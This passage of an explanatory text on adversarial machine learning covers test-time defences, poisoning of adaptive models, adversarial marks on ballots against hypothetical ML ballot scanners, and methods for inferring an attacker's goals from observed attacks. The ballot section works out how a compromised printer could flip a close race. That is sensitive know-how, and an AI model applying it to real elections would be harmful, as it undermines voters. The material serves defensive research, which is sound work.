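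The guarantee fails if the true limit on how far applicants can raise their scores lies outside the assumed range. A wider range is more likely to include the true limit, but it can make the guarantee worthless. If the lender knows that the limit is between 1 and 2.5 points, a cut-off of 5.75 gets every decision right. If he knows only that it is between 0.5 and 4 points, every cut-off has a worst-case error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than approving everyone. He can guarantee perfect decisions only if the range is narrower than the 2-point gap between the two groups. Finding out how hard it is to raise a score by a point would help him more than a better training algorithm.

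## Deciding who sees the test instance, and when

The lender in the last section set his cut-off before anyone applied, so he had to guess how far applicants could raise their scores. If he had waited for the applications, he would have known the submitted scores but not the true ones. A threat model should therefore specify who sees the test instance, and when.

| Question | Usual assumption | A case where it is false |
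|---|---|---|
| Does the learner know the clean instance? | No | An insurer obtains proof of an applicant's age |
| Can the learner adjust his defence after the altered input arrives? | No, he fixes the model first | An email provider updates its filter on each day's messages before sorting them |
| Does the attacker see the clean instance before she chooses her change? | Yes | Someone tampers with a blank form before another person fills it in |

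### When the damage depends on the clean instance

In a linear model the clean instance drops out of the calculation, so Bob could find the worst attack before there were any prices. This fails for a function as simple as f(x) = x². If the attacker adds α to the input, the output changes by

(x + α)² − x² = 2xα + α².

With a budget of 1, the attacker does the most damage by moving x one unit further from zero, which changes the output by 2|x| + 1.

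| Clean instance | Largest change to the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 100 | 201 |

The damage has no maximum over all x, so a learner who prepares for the worst clean instance can't compare his options. Suppose the model computes x₁² + 3x₂², the attacker can change each input by up to 1, and the learner can verify one input. The worst loss is 3(2|x₂| + 1) if he verifies x₁ and 2|x₁| + 1 if he verifies x₂. Both are unbounded, so comparing their worst cases gives him no reason to prefer either.

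One solution is to bound the inputs. If x₁ lies between −10 and 10 and x₂ between −2 and 2, the worst-case loss is 15 if the learner verifies x₁ and 21 if he verifies x₂, so he should verify x₁. He can enforce these ranges by refusing any input outside them. The clean instance might still lie up to one unit beyond the range, but in this example that doesn't change the worst-case losses.

The other solution is to average over data. Suppose that in past data the absolute value of x₁ averaged 2 and that of x₂ averaged 1.5. Verifying x₁ then leaves an average loss of 12 and verifying x₂ leaves 5, so the learner should verify x₂. The answer changes because large values of x₁ do a lot of damage but are rare.

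The bounded calculation guarantees a limit on the loss for every input in the range. The average describes only inputs that resemble the past data, and it doesn't limit the loss on any one of them. A learner who verifies x₂ can still lose 21 when x₁ is 10.

Most research on robust classifiers averages over inputs. Adversarial training, for example, takes the worst case over the attacker's changes to each input, then averages over the inputs. Robust accuracy is also an average. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard described earlier has a robust accuracy of about 74%, so attacks fail on roughly three out of four randomly chosen pictures. An attacker who can choose her starting picture will choose one from the remaining quarter. The average is therefore a better measure against an attacker who has to take inputs as they come, such as someone who tampers with other people's data in transit,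 than against one who writes her own.

### What the learner gains by waiting

A learner who waits for the input can avoid both solutions. If he receives a 3 and the attacker's budget is 1, the clean instance was between 2 and 4. The correct output was therefore between 4 and 16, so his output of 9 is off by at most 7. He doesn't need a range for all inputs or any past data.

The learner can also decide what to verify after he sees the input. If he receives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, he should verify x₂, which leaves a loss of at most 3. If he receives x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.5, he should verify x₁, which leaves a loss of at most 6. These bounds hold even if the attacker knows his rule in advance, as long as she can't change the input again after he has chosen.

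Waiting helps here because verification gives the learner new information. Many test-time defences collect none and only process the input, for example by removing noise, before classifying it. If such a defence handles one input at a time and uses no randomness, the defence and the model together form a fixed function. An attacker who knows both can attack the combination like any other model. The extra processing may improve the function, but the learner still commits to it before the attacker chooses her input.

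The learner benefits from moving second only if he has something the attacker could not know or control when she chose her change, such as an independent check, a fresh random draw, or other inputs that arrived with hers.

### Learning from a batch of test inputs

Transductive defences use those other inputs. They collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs, update the model on the batch, and only then classify it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, describe the order of moves as follows:

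1. The learner trains a model on clean, labelled data.
2. The attacker takes a batch of clean test inputs and alters each one within her limits. She knows the model, the training data and the learner's updating procedure, but not the random numbers that the procedure will use.
3. The learner receives the altered batch, without labels, and produces a new model from it.
4. The new model classifies that batch, and its accuracy on the batch is all that counts.

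Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for a game of this kind in which the attacker can replace the test inputs with anything at all. She can send inputs unlike any in the training data, whose labels the learner has no way to work out, so he needs the right to abstain. He picks a set S of inputs that he is willing to classify and answers "don't know" to the rest. As Chen and colleagues restate the theorem, two quantities are both at most some number ε\* with high probability, whatever the attacker sends:

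- the share of the received batch that the learner accepts and gets wrong;
- the share of the original, clean batch that falls outside S.

Suppose ε\* is 2% and a spammer alters 400 messages in a batch of 1,000. The provider gives a wrong verdict on at most 20 messages and refuses at most 20 of the 600 she left alone. The theorem doesn't limit how many of the 400 altered messages he refuses, which hardly matters if they are all her own spam. But if she is intercepting other people's mail, she may be able to get all 400 refused.

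The theorem covers model classes with limited flexibility (bounded VC dimension). Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed URejectron, a version that builds S without labels by training a second model to decide which inputs to accept. Chen and colleagues tested URejectron with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs, in batches that were half ordinary pictures and half attacks.

URejectron worked as intended against one standard attack. With another, the altered pictures looked very similar to clean ones, got past the second model, and caused many errors. In a third test, Chen and colleagues made harmless changes to the ordinary pictures, such as slightly raising the brightness. The classifier still got these pictures right, but URejectron rejected all of them. The guarantee limits only the rejection of clean inputs, so a learner whose inputs vary in harmless ways could still reject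 most of them.

Other transductive defences always give an answer. Runtime masking and cleansing, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2020, retrains the model on examples close to each test input before classifying it. This makes an attack harder to compute, because every change the attacker makes to the input also changes the model she is trying to fool, and she can't follow a gradient through the retraining. Chen and colleagues overcame this by attacking several models at once, looking for inputs that fool every model the learner might produce from the attacker's batch or a similar one. Since attacks often carry over between similar models, the attacker can work with a small representative set. This broke the defence in the settings where its designers had tested it.

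Chen and colleagues still think the approach has promise. They combined adversarial training with a step that makes the network represent the test batch and the training data in similar ways. Against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 41.06% with adversarial training alone to 53.53%. They also proved that on some problems a transductive learner can achieve some robustness while a learner with a fixed model can't achieve any. They caution that the results are preliminary and that the method takes a lot of computing. They also designed the attacks themselves, and someone else may find a stronger one.

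### Nine test-time defences, tested again

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine test-time defences for image classifiers. Their attacker knew the full defence, including any additional networks, but not its random draws. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for the layer-by-layer defence, where the budget was 2/255. The last column shows how much longer the defended model took to classify an image.

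| What the defence does after the picture arrives | Published accuracy | Retested accuracy | Same network without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the features through a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Adds noise and adjusts the picture | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Adjusts the picture to meet a hand-written objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
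| Adjusts the picture with the help of a second network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Adjusts the picture in many steps, using a collection of other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Corrects the network's internal values layer by layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Adjusts the picture to do better on a task that needs no labels | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Adjusts the picture in a single step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
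| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every published figure was too high, by between 5 and 52 percentage points. Of the first five defences, which were added to networks that were already robust, four made the network slightly worse and one made no difference. The last four improved the networks they were added to, but the results were all well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

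The defence in the first row shows how a standard tool can mislead a tester. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and tested the resulting pictures on the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original picture if it can't find a successful attack, or if the network already gets the picture wrong. The underlying network resisted most attacks, so most of the "attacked" pictures were unaltered. Croce and colleagues reran the test with an attack that altered every picture as harmfully as it could, and accuracy on 1,000 pictures fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. That is 1.7 points below the undefended network, a small gap for a sample of this size, so the safest conclusion is that the defence doesn't help.

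Slowing a classification by a factor of 518 raises its time from a hundredth of a second to about five seconds. A tester has to run the defence again at every step of an attack, so the slowest defences are also the hardest to test properly. Croce and colleagues don't reject the whole approach, and they recommend ways to evaluate future versions. But anyone who proposes a test-time defence should report the underlying model's accuracy without it, since the published accuracies in the table would look much less impressive beside that figure.

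### Attacking a model that is no longer there

Some test-time defences still assume an attacker who doesn't know about them. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, defend CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Their defence needs no training:

1. It adds a little random noise to the picture, then a larger amount, and measures how far CLIP's features for the picture move each time. Call the relative increase r.
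2. It makes ten noisy copies of the picture, with a noise level of 0.03 + 0.042r, and averages their features.
3. It moves the picture's original features towards that average and past it, to twice the distance.
4. It uses the corrected features only if r, plus a measure of how much CLIP's answer changes under mild distortions, is at least 0.7. Otherwise it leaves the picture alone.

The table shows average accuracy over 12 datasets.

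| ℓ∞ budget | CLIP without a defence | Best earlier test-time defence | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.52% | 66.14% | 65.38% |
| 1/255 | 3.40% | 55.86% | 58.47% |
| 4/255 | 0.07% | 49.62% | 61.04% |
| 8/255 | 0.03% | 30.83% | 59.92% |
| 16/255 | 0.02% | 13.33% | 59.83% |

In these results the attacker computes her change against the undefended CLIP, and the defence is applied only afterwards. Malik and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers can download CLIP but don't know what a particular user has added to it. They take this setting from five earlier defences, so their comparison is consistent with previous work.

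The results show that this attacker could be stronger. A budget of 16/255 includes every change that a budget of 1/255 allows, so accuracy against the best attack can't rise with the budget. But ReACT-CLIP does slightly better at 16/255 than at 1/255, and in a test with a longer attack on nine of the datasets, its accuracy rose from 58.99% to 64.25%. Malik and colleagues explain that weakly attacked pictures are harder to tell from clean ones. The step that decides whether to intervene caught 93.24% of attacks at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255. An attacker who knew this could leave most of her budget unused, and one with a copy of the defence could search for changes that keep r low.

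The results are good evidence about an attacker who posts an altered picture to mislead any service that uses CLIP, but much weaker evidence about one who targets a service known to run ReACT-CLIP, whose code is public.

### When adapting gives the attacker a way in

A model that learns from its test inputs can learn the wrong things from them. Test-time adaptation methods update a model as inputs arrive, usually to cope with ordinary changes such as new weather in road images. In one of these methods, test-time training, the network has a side task of predicting how far a picture has been rotated. This needs no human labels, because the program rotates the picture itself. For each new picture, the network trains on this task, classifies the picture, and keeps the updated weights for the next one.

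In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four test-time adaptation methods. Their attacker can send inputs but sees no outputs. She knows roughly what the training data looked like, trains a substitute model on similar data, and uses it to prepare harmful pictures. Ten of these pictures lowered the accuracy of a model using test-time training from 76.20% to 41.83%. When harmful pictures made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by 6.13 percentage points. Cong and colleagues tried four countermeasures, including adversarial training, and found none effective.

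This attack doesn't fit the first section's distinction between decision-time attacks and poisoning. The attacker only alters test inputs, but this harms everyone whose inputs arrive later. With test-time training, the learner can prevent this by restoring the original weights after every picture, but the method works much better when it keeps its updates. Methods that update on a batch also let one person's input affect the others in that batch. A threat model for an adaptive system should therefore state how much of the stream an attacker can supply and how long the model keeps the updates it made from her inputs.

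In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) try to limit the damage while keeping the updates. Their method makes several distorted copies of each picture, using at least one step on each copy, such as blurring, that should weaken an attack. It compares the network's features for the original and its copies, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and uses a weighted average of the remaining predictions for both the answer and the update. They report that this makes several adaptation methods more resistant to attack on three image collections. But they prepared the attacks in advance on a substitute model. An attacker who knew about the method would look for changes that survive blurring, and the original picture would then no longer stand out from its copies.

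### Attackers who choose before they see the input

So far the attacker has always seen the clean instance before altering it. If she hasn't, she must choose one change that works for whatever arrives. The two attackers solve different problems:

- one who sees each input gets the average over x of the maximum over α of her gain;
- one who doesn't gets the maximum over α of the average over x of her gain.

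An attacker who can't see the test instance can never gain more on average than one who can. Suppose f(x) = x², x is 10 or −10 equally often, and the attacker wants to raise the output by changing x by at most 1. If she can see x, she moves it away from zero and always gains 21. If she can't see x and always adds 1, she gains 21 half the time and loses 19 the other half, for an average gain of 1. No other fixed change does better. With a linear model, seeing x would make no difference, because the same change raises every output by the same amount.

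A fixed change of this kind is a universal perturbation. Standard robust accuracy allows her a separate change for each input, so it overstates what she can do. To measure her real chances, the learner should look for the one change that causes the most errors across his test set. Reusing the change is also risky for her, because a learner who identifies it can check later inputs for it or subtract it.

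A learner can rely on the attacker not seeing the input only if something in the system, such as the use of paper ballots, forces the attacker to act first.

### Marks on a blank ballot

Most American voters fill in a bubble next to a candidate's name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) study what could happen if scanners used machine learning for this. They attack common image classifiers trained on pictures of bubbles, not a model from any real scanner.

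In one attack on ballot scanners, the attacker controls the company that prints the ballots. She prints faint marks inside a bubble, which has to look empty when the voter receives it. She knows what the blank bubble looks like, and since all the bubbles are supposed to be identical, she can use the same altered one on every ballot. But she doesn't know whether the voter will fill it in. If the voter does, the ink covers her marks, so she can make a scanner read a blank bubble as filled but not a filled bubble as blank.

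The effect on the count depends on the voter:

- A voter who skips the race appears to have voted for the attacker's candidate.
- A voter who chose that candidate anyway makes no difference.
- A voter who chose the opponent appears to have voted twice. The scanner should return the ballot, but some voters will submit it anyway, and then it counts for neither candidate.

Suppose 45% of voters choose the leading candidate, 43% choose the attacker's, and 12% skip the race, as happened in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020. Every ballot carries the altered bubble, and the scanner misreads a share s of them. Like Mahmood and colleagues, assume that 30% of voters whose ballots come back submit them unchanged. The attacker's candidate gains 0.12s and the leader loses 0.45 × 0.3 × s = 0.135s. The 2-point lead disappears once s passes about 7.8%. (The vote shares in the paper's own example leave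 7% of ballots unaccounted for, but its result is similar.)

A classifier that resists 90% of attacks would therefore still fail to protect this election. Because only the totals matter, an average over inputs is the right measure, but it has to be far higher than image researchers are used to. The attacker also has reasons to hold back. Officials will probably become suspicious if many voters have to ask for a new ballot more than once. A win by less than half a point often leads to a hand recount, where people would see the bubbles as blank.

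Mahmood and colleagues tested altered bubbles first as digital images, then after printing them on an office laser printer and scanning them. The table shows how many of 500 altered blank bubbles each model still classified as blank. These alterations had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which the researchers judged invisible on paper.

| Model | Digital image | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (a linear classifier) | 0% | 0% |
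| CaiT (a transformer network) | 0% | 13.6% |
| Twins (a transformer network) | 0% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 (a convolutional network) | 0% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 (a convolutional network) | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleCNN (a small convolutional network) | 0% | 100% |

The digital test suggests that all six models are useless against this attacker. But printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, which destroys much of a faint signal. After printing, only the first three models misread enough bubbles to overturn the 2-point lead. The SVM also misread about 15% of unaltered printed bubbles, so it would be unusable even without an attack.

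The other three models are not necessarily safe. The attacks did not account for the printer or for a second network that cleaned up each scan before classification. ResNet-20's accuracy also rose to 99.6% when the budget doubled, which again suggests that a better attack exists. Mahmood and colleagues point out that future attacks could include the clean-up network in their calculations.

In the digital tests, the standard attack at this budget left ResNet-20 with 64.7% accuracy on a test that included filled bubbles, even though the network had no defence. The network gave one answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded the other answer's probability down to zero, which made the gradient zero too. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to an objective that used the scores before this rounding, accuracy fell to 0%.

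In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed six kinds of attack against four models and worked out how the chance of changing an election result depends on the number of altered ballots.

### Altered ballots without access to the classifier

In both studies, the attacker knows the classifier's weights. Mahmood and colleagues defend this assumption by citing federal guidelines that require manufacturers to publish how their machines read marks. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) consider this reading too broad, because the guidelines may not cover a network's weights. Their attacker can only query the classifier. Some of their attacks use up to 60,000 queries on a single bubble, so an attacker would probably need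 their own scanner or a copy of its software.

The study compared five attacks that work by repeated queries with several that use a substitute model. The table shows accuracy for four of the study's eight models under one attack of each kind. The query attack, Square, repaints small squares of the image and keeps each change that lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The substitute attack limits the total change summed over all pixels (an ℓ1 budget).

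| Model | Square, digital | Square, printed | Substitute, digital | Substitute, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.4% | 100% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| VGG16 | 49.6% | 100% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| SVM | 50.0% | 87.2% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Acharya and colleagues conclude that printing weakens black-box attacks even more than white-box ones. This holds for the query attacks, but the substitute attack in the table worked better on paper than on screen against six of the eight models. A likely reason is that, for the printed tests, they trained the substitute on bubbles that had already been printed and scanned. Four models got every printed bubble right under all five query attacks but scored only 52.2% to 68.8% under the substitute attack.

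These scores can't be used directly in the vote calculation, because half of the test bubbles were filled in and a printer can't cause errors on those. A score near 50% could mean that the model misread every blank bubble, which would decide an election, or every filled one, which this attacker can't cause. A study of compromised printers should report the two kinds of error separately and let the attacker print and scan practice sheets before the ballots go out.

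## Revising the threat model from attacks already seen

An election office that discovers altered ballots can compare them with the approved design to see what the printer changed. This gives it some evidence for checking its assumptions about what an attacker would know, want and be able to do, which until then were only guesses.

Choi and colleagues propose a method for this called SHERLOC. It uses the triple (K, C, O) from the first section: the attacker's knowledge of the model, the limits on her changes, and her objective. Anyone who knows the triple can work out her best change to a given input. SHERLOC works backwards from her changes to infer the triple.

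### From the attack back to the attacker

Suppose the learner has several clean instances xᵢ and knows the change αᵢ that the attacker made to each one. Write α̂ᵢ(K, C, O) for the change that an attacker with a given triple would have chosen for xᵢ. SHERLOC looks for the triple that solves

minimise over K, C and O: the sum over i of ‖αᵢ − α̂ᵢ(K, C, O)‖² + λ × D(K, C, O).

D measures how far the triple is from what the learner believed before he saw any attacks. The search works like this:

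1. Start with a guess at the attacker.
2. Work out the change she would make to each clean instance.
3. Compare these with the observed changes, and adjust the guess to bring the two closer together.
4. Repeat until the gap stops shrinking, then try again from other starting guesses and keep the best result.

The weight λ depends on how competent the learner thinks the attacker is. If the attacker usually finds her best attack, each change is good evidence about her, so λ should be small. If she makes mistakes, the learner should rely more on his earlier beliefs.

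### Different attackers who make the same attack

Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, an observed attack isn't enough to determine the attacker's K, C and O. Their theorem covers an attacker who moves the outputs as far as possible from their original values, weighting each output, while keeping her change to the input inside an ellipsoid. Whatever the learner assumes about any two of K, C and O, it can choose the third so that the observed attack is the attacker's best one.

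For example, suppose an electricity company forecasts tomorrow's demand in two towns, one northern and one southern. Each forecast equals today's reading from that town's meter. The company discovers that someone raised the northern reading by 2 and left the southern one alone. At least three attackers could have done this. In the table, α₁ and α₂ are the changes to the northern and southern readings, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors the attacker expects to cause in the two forecasts.

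| | What she believes | What limits her | What she maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Each forecast equals its reading | α₁² + α₂² ≤ 4 | 4e₁² + e₂² |
| **Beth** | Each forecast equals its reading | α₁² + 4α₂² ≤ 4 | e₁² + e₂² |
| **Cleo** | The northern forecast is twice its reading | α₁² + α₂² ≤ 4 | e₁² + e₂² |

Ann cares more about the north, Beth finds the southern meter harder to alter, and Cleo is wrong about the model. All three do best by moving the northern reading by 2, up or down, because only the size of the error counts.

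Even if the company knew two parts of the triple, it couldn't work out the third exactly. For example, Ann would make the same change if she weighted northern errors ten times as heavily instead of four times. Observing more attacks wouldn't help, because in a linear model the best change is the same for every clean instance.

The differences start to matter when the company responds. If it secures the northern meter, Ann and Cleo will move the southern reading by 2, but Beth can only move it by 1. The company can't determine from the log of past attacks which shift to expect.

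The theorem needs some conditions that its statement leaves out. If the attacker's limits are fixed, the observed attack must use her whole budget, since otherwise she could have done more damage with a larger change. The proof for the objective also needs an invertible model matrix, so the model must have as many outputs as inputs. With a single output, changing its weight doesn't change which attack is best, so adjusting the objective can't account for an arbitrary attack. The proof for the limits uses an ellipsoid on which every attack that uses the full budget does equally well, so the observed attack is only one of many best attacks. Making the other directions harder, as in Beth's case, breaks the tie.

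### How much SHERLOC recovered

Choi and colleagues tested SHERLOC on simulated attackers, using synthetic data and three real datasets. They scored each inferred part of the triple on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 matches a simple baseline, and negative scores are worse than the baseline.

For linear models, SHERLOC reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but learned little about the attacker. In one test, it was given the shape and size of the attacker's ellipsoid and only had to find the orientation. Its score on synthetic data was 1.00 with 2 features, 0.17 with 8 and 0.07 with 16. Its score for recovering the attacker's objective also fell, from 1.00 with 2 features to between 0.1 and 0.3 with 4 to 16.

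This may be because the ellipsoid's orientation has many more unknowns in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, the orientation is a single angle, and each attack supplies two numbers. In 16 dimensions, it depends on 120 angles, but each attack supplies only 16 numbers, and further attacks add little if they all point the same way.

Polynomial models, which use squares and products of the features, gave better results. In these models, the effect of a change depends on the clean instance, so each attack can reveal something new. The table shows scores for models with squares and pairwise products. The real data come from handwritten digits recorded with a pen.

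| | Synthetic data | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | About 1.0 with up to 16 features | 0.19 to 0.49 |
| **Objective** | About 1.0 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| **Knowledge** | 0.46 to 0.50 with 12 features, 0.64 to 0.72 with 16 | 0.31 or 0.38 |

(Choi and colleagues give both figures in the last cell, one in a table and one in the text.)

On real data, SHERLOC recovered only the attacker's objective well. Its score for the limits on a breast cancer dataset was −4.4 with a polynomial model and −11.7 with a linear one, so the learner would have done much better keeping the baseline. The scores on synthetic data also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they come from the best version among those that reproduced the attacks. A learner couldn't identify that version without knowing the true attacker.

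Collecting more attacks hardly improved the estimate of what the attacker knows. With 12 features, the score for knowledge rose from 0.46–0.48 after 100 attacks to 0.49–0.50 after 5,000. One reason is probably that many different beliefs lead to the same attack. If the attacker doubled every coefficient in her assumed model, her best attack would often stay the same.

### Whether the wrong attacker can still give the right defence

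Choi and colleagues argue that the learner may not need the true attacker. They trained models to resist the inferred attacker, the true attacker, and a baseline attacker based on what the learner knew before he saw any attacks. The share of the possible gain that SHERLOC obtained is

(result with the inferred attacker − result with the baseline) / (result with the true attacker − result with the baseline).

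The denominator is the possible gain, which is the most that better information about the attacker could add. For the energy data, the table gives this gain as an increase in R² (the share of variation that a regression model explains). For the rest, it gives the increase in the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

| Inferred part | Model and data | Possible gain | Share obtained |
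|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Linear, energy use | 0.14 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Knowledge | Linear, handwritten digits | 0.065 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Knowledge | Linear, breast cancer | 0.04 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Knowledge | Polynomial, handwritten digits | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Objective | Polynomial, handwritten digits | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.72 to 1.05 |

The defence obtained a high share of the possible gain even where SHERLOC badly misjudged the attacker. On the digits with a linear model, SHERLOC's score for her knowledge was close to zero, yet the defence obtained at least 95% of the possible gain. This makes sense because the learner trains on the attacks he expects, and two attackers who make the same attacks give him the same training examples.

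Most of the possible gains are small, however. With the inferred objective, the model's probability for the correct class rose by only about 0.01 to 0.03. A share of 1.05 means the inferred attacker was slightly more useful than the true one, but this is probably noise because the ratio's denominator is so small. The table also shows only the favourable cases, where knowing the true attacker made a measurable difference. For inferred limits, the possible gain was generally below 0.02, too small for Choi and colleagues to judge the method.

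In the objective experiments, the learner also knew in advance how unequally the attacker weighted different directions in the output, but not which directions got the larger weights. A control with this information but no attacks obtained 0.15 to 0.20 of the possible gain, so most of the improvement came from the attacks.

Before a learner tries to infer which attacker he faces, he can estimate how much knowing would help. He simulates a few plausible attackers, trains a model against each, and tests every model against all of them. If the models do about equally well, he has little reason to find out.

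The argument that modelling the wrong attacker is good enough also assumes that she keeps making the same attacks after the learner changes his defence. This assumption is reasonable if she works from an old copy of the model that she never updates. It fails for the electricity company, whose three attackers behave alike only until the company secures the northern meter.

### What the learner must already know

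SHERLOC requires the learner to know the form of the attacker in advance, including whether her limits are an ellipsoid or a separate cap on each feature, and whether she wants a particular output or any large error. The method then estimates the parameters of that form. If he assumes an ellipsoid but she is limited by the number of features she can change, it will still return the ellipsoid that fits best. The calculation above also fits one attacker to the whole log, so a learner facing several attackers would first have to work out who made which attack.

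The method also needs each attack paired with its clean instance, because the learner can't compute the attacker's change without the original. Under the standard assumptions, the learner doesn't have the original. Some learners do get it later, such as an insurer that checks an applicant's documents after a claim, but an email provider almost never does.

Even a log with reliable pairs can mislead, because the defence in place affects which attacks enter it. Suppose Bob, the forecaster in the stock example, has verified Thursday's price for a year. Every successful attack in his log will be on Wednesday's price, since Alice can't lie about Thursday's. If he concludes that he should protect Wednesday's price instead and switches his verification to it, his worst loss rises from 3.25 to 3.81.

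An attacker who knows that the learner studies her attacks can also mislead him on purpose. She might use half her budget for a month, wait for him to retrain against that smaller limit, and then use the full budget. In a linear model with squared loss, she gives up three-quarters of the damage she could have done that month. This makes sense only if she expects to gain more later, so the learner should worry about it most when one late attack could do a lot of harm. SHERLOC allows for an attacker who makes mistakes, but not for one who deliberately chooses suboptimal attacks.

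### Reconstructing the clean input from an attacked picture

For images, the learner may be able to estimate the missing clean input. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet pictures. Given only an attacked picture, the network estimates the clean one, and subtracting that estimate from the attacked picture gives an estimate of the attacker's change. Training rewards the network for matching the clean picture's pixels and for producing estimates that are classified the same way as the true pictures.

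The classifier gave the estimated clean picture the same label as the true one in 85.71% of cases. When Gong and colleagues added the estimated change to the true clean picture, the classifier gave the result the same label as the attacked picture in 80.43% of cases. A network trained only to match pixels scored 42.80% and 71.97% on the same two measures. The method also worked on AutoAttack, which it hadn't trained on, scoring 94.58% and 88.39%.

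It did much worse against an attacker who had a copy of the network and designed her changes to survive it, with scores falling to 36.29% and 57.11%. Some of the drop may come from her ℓ∞ budget of 20/255, which allowed larger changes than in the other tests. Still, SHERLOC would be working from poor estimates of the clean inputs when the attacker knows about the inference.

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, study when it is possible in principle to recover an attacked picture's correct class and the norm that limited the attack. They build one collection of clean training pictures, grouped by class, and another of attacks on those pictures, grouped by class and norm. They try to write a new attacked picture as a combination of items from as few groups as possible. They prove that this finds the correct class and norm if the items in the right groups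 cover the possible pictures and attacks closely enough and all the other groups are far enough away.

In their experiments the class was much easier to recover than the norm:

| | Correct class | Correct norm, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| **Faces** | 96.3% | 55.7% |
| **Handwritten digits** | 82.8% | 51.9% |

Random guessing would get the norm right a third of the time. The method barely beat this for ℓ1 attacks, with 39% accuracy on faces and 36.6% on digits. A learner who used these predictions to choose a perturbation set would often train against the wrong norm.

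Other methods try to identify the algorithm that produced the attack. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier to tell which of five attack algorithms, if any, had altered a picture. The table shows its accuracy with different inputs.

| What the classifier receives | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
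| The picture alone | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| The picture and an estimate of the change | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| The picture and the true change | 94.2% | 95.7% |

The classifier recognised only 12% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures as clean when given the picture alone. The estimates helped greatly, although they were less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of ten. Some algorithms also leave similar traces. *PRAT* (2023), which studies the same problem, reports that its classifier often confuses three attacks that all make very small changes tailored to each picture.

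Knowing the algorithm can help an investigator link several incidents, but it reveals little about the attacker, because anyone can download these tools and run them with a different budget or target. Souri and colleagues present their work as a study of how attacks differ, not as a defence.

### When a log justifies a narrower threat model

An attack in the log proves that someone could make that change. If it lies outside the learner's perturbation set, the set is too small, and the learner should enlarge it and retrain, for example with the updating method that Dai and colleagues propose for new attacks. But attacks inside the set, however many, can't prove that nobody can go beyond it, so the learner needs much stronger evidence to shrink the set than to enlarge it.

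A random sample can put an upper bound on how common larger attacks are. Suppose an insurer checks a random selection of applications against official documents and finds 300 false ones, none of which misstates the applicant's age by more than five years. The insurer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of false applications exceed that amount. This may be enough for setting prices, because a few larger lies won't ruin the insurer, but not for a learner who can't tolerate a single successful attack. The bound also applies only to applications made under the old rules, and applicants may lie differently once the insurer announces new ones.

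A learner has a reasonable case for narrowing his threat model on the basis of a log if:

- he knows the clean instances from a source the attacker can't alter;
- he chose which inputs to check at random, and didn't check only those that looked suspicious;
- the attackers faced the same defence as the one he plans to use, or he has allowed for the difference;
- something other than the log explains why attackers stay within the limit;
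- he will keep checking, and can return to the wider set before a new kind of attack does serious harm.

The fourth condition matters most when the attacker can adapt. An email provider can rely on spammers never altering its delivery records because they have no access to them, and the log only confirms this. But if spammers have never used a certain kind of image but could, the provider can't rely on that continuing, because they may start as soon as the filter stops looking for it.

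If these conditions don't hold, the learner can still use the log to set priorities within the wider threat model. He first rules out every defence whose worst-case loss under that model is higher than he can accept. From the rest, he picks the one that does best against the attacks he has seen. Even if the next attacker behaves differently from those in the log, the learner's loss will be no higher than he can accept, as long as she stays within the wider threat model.
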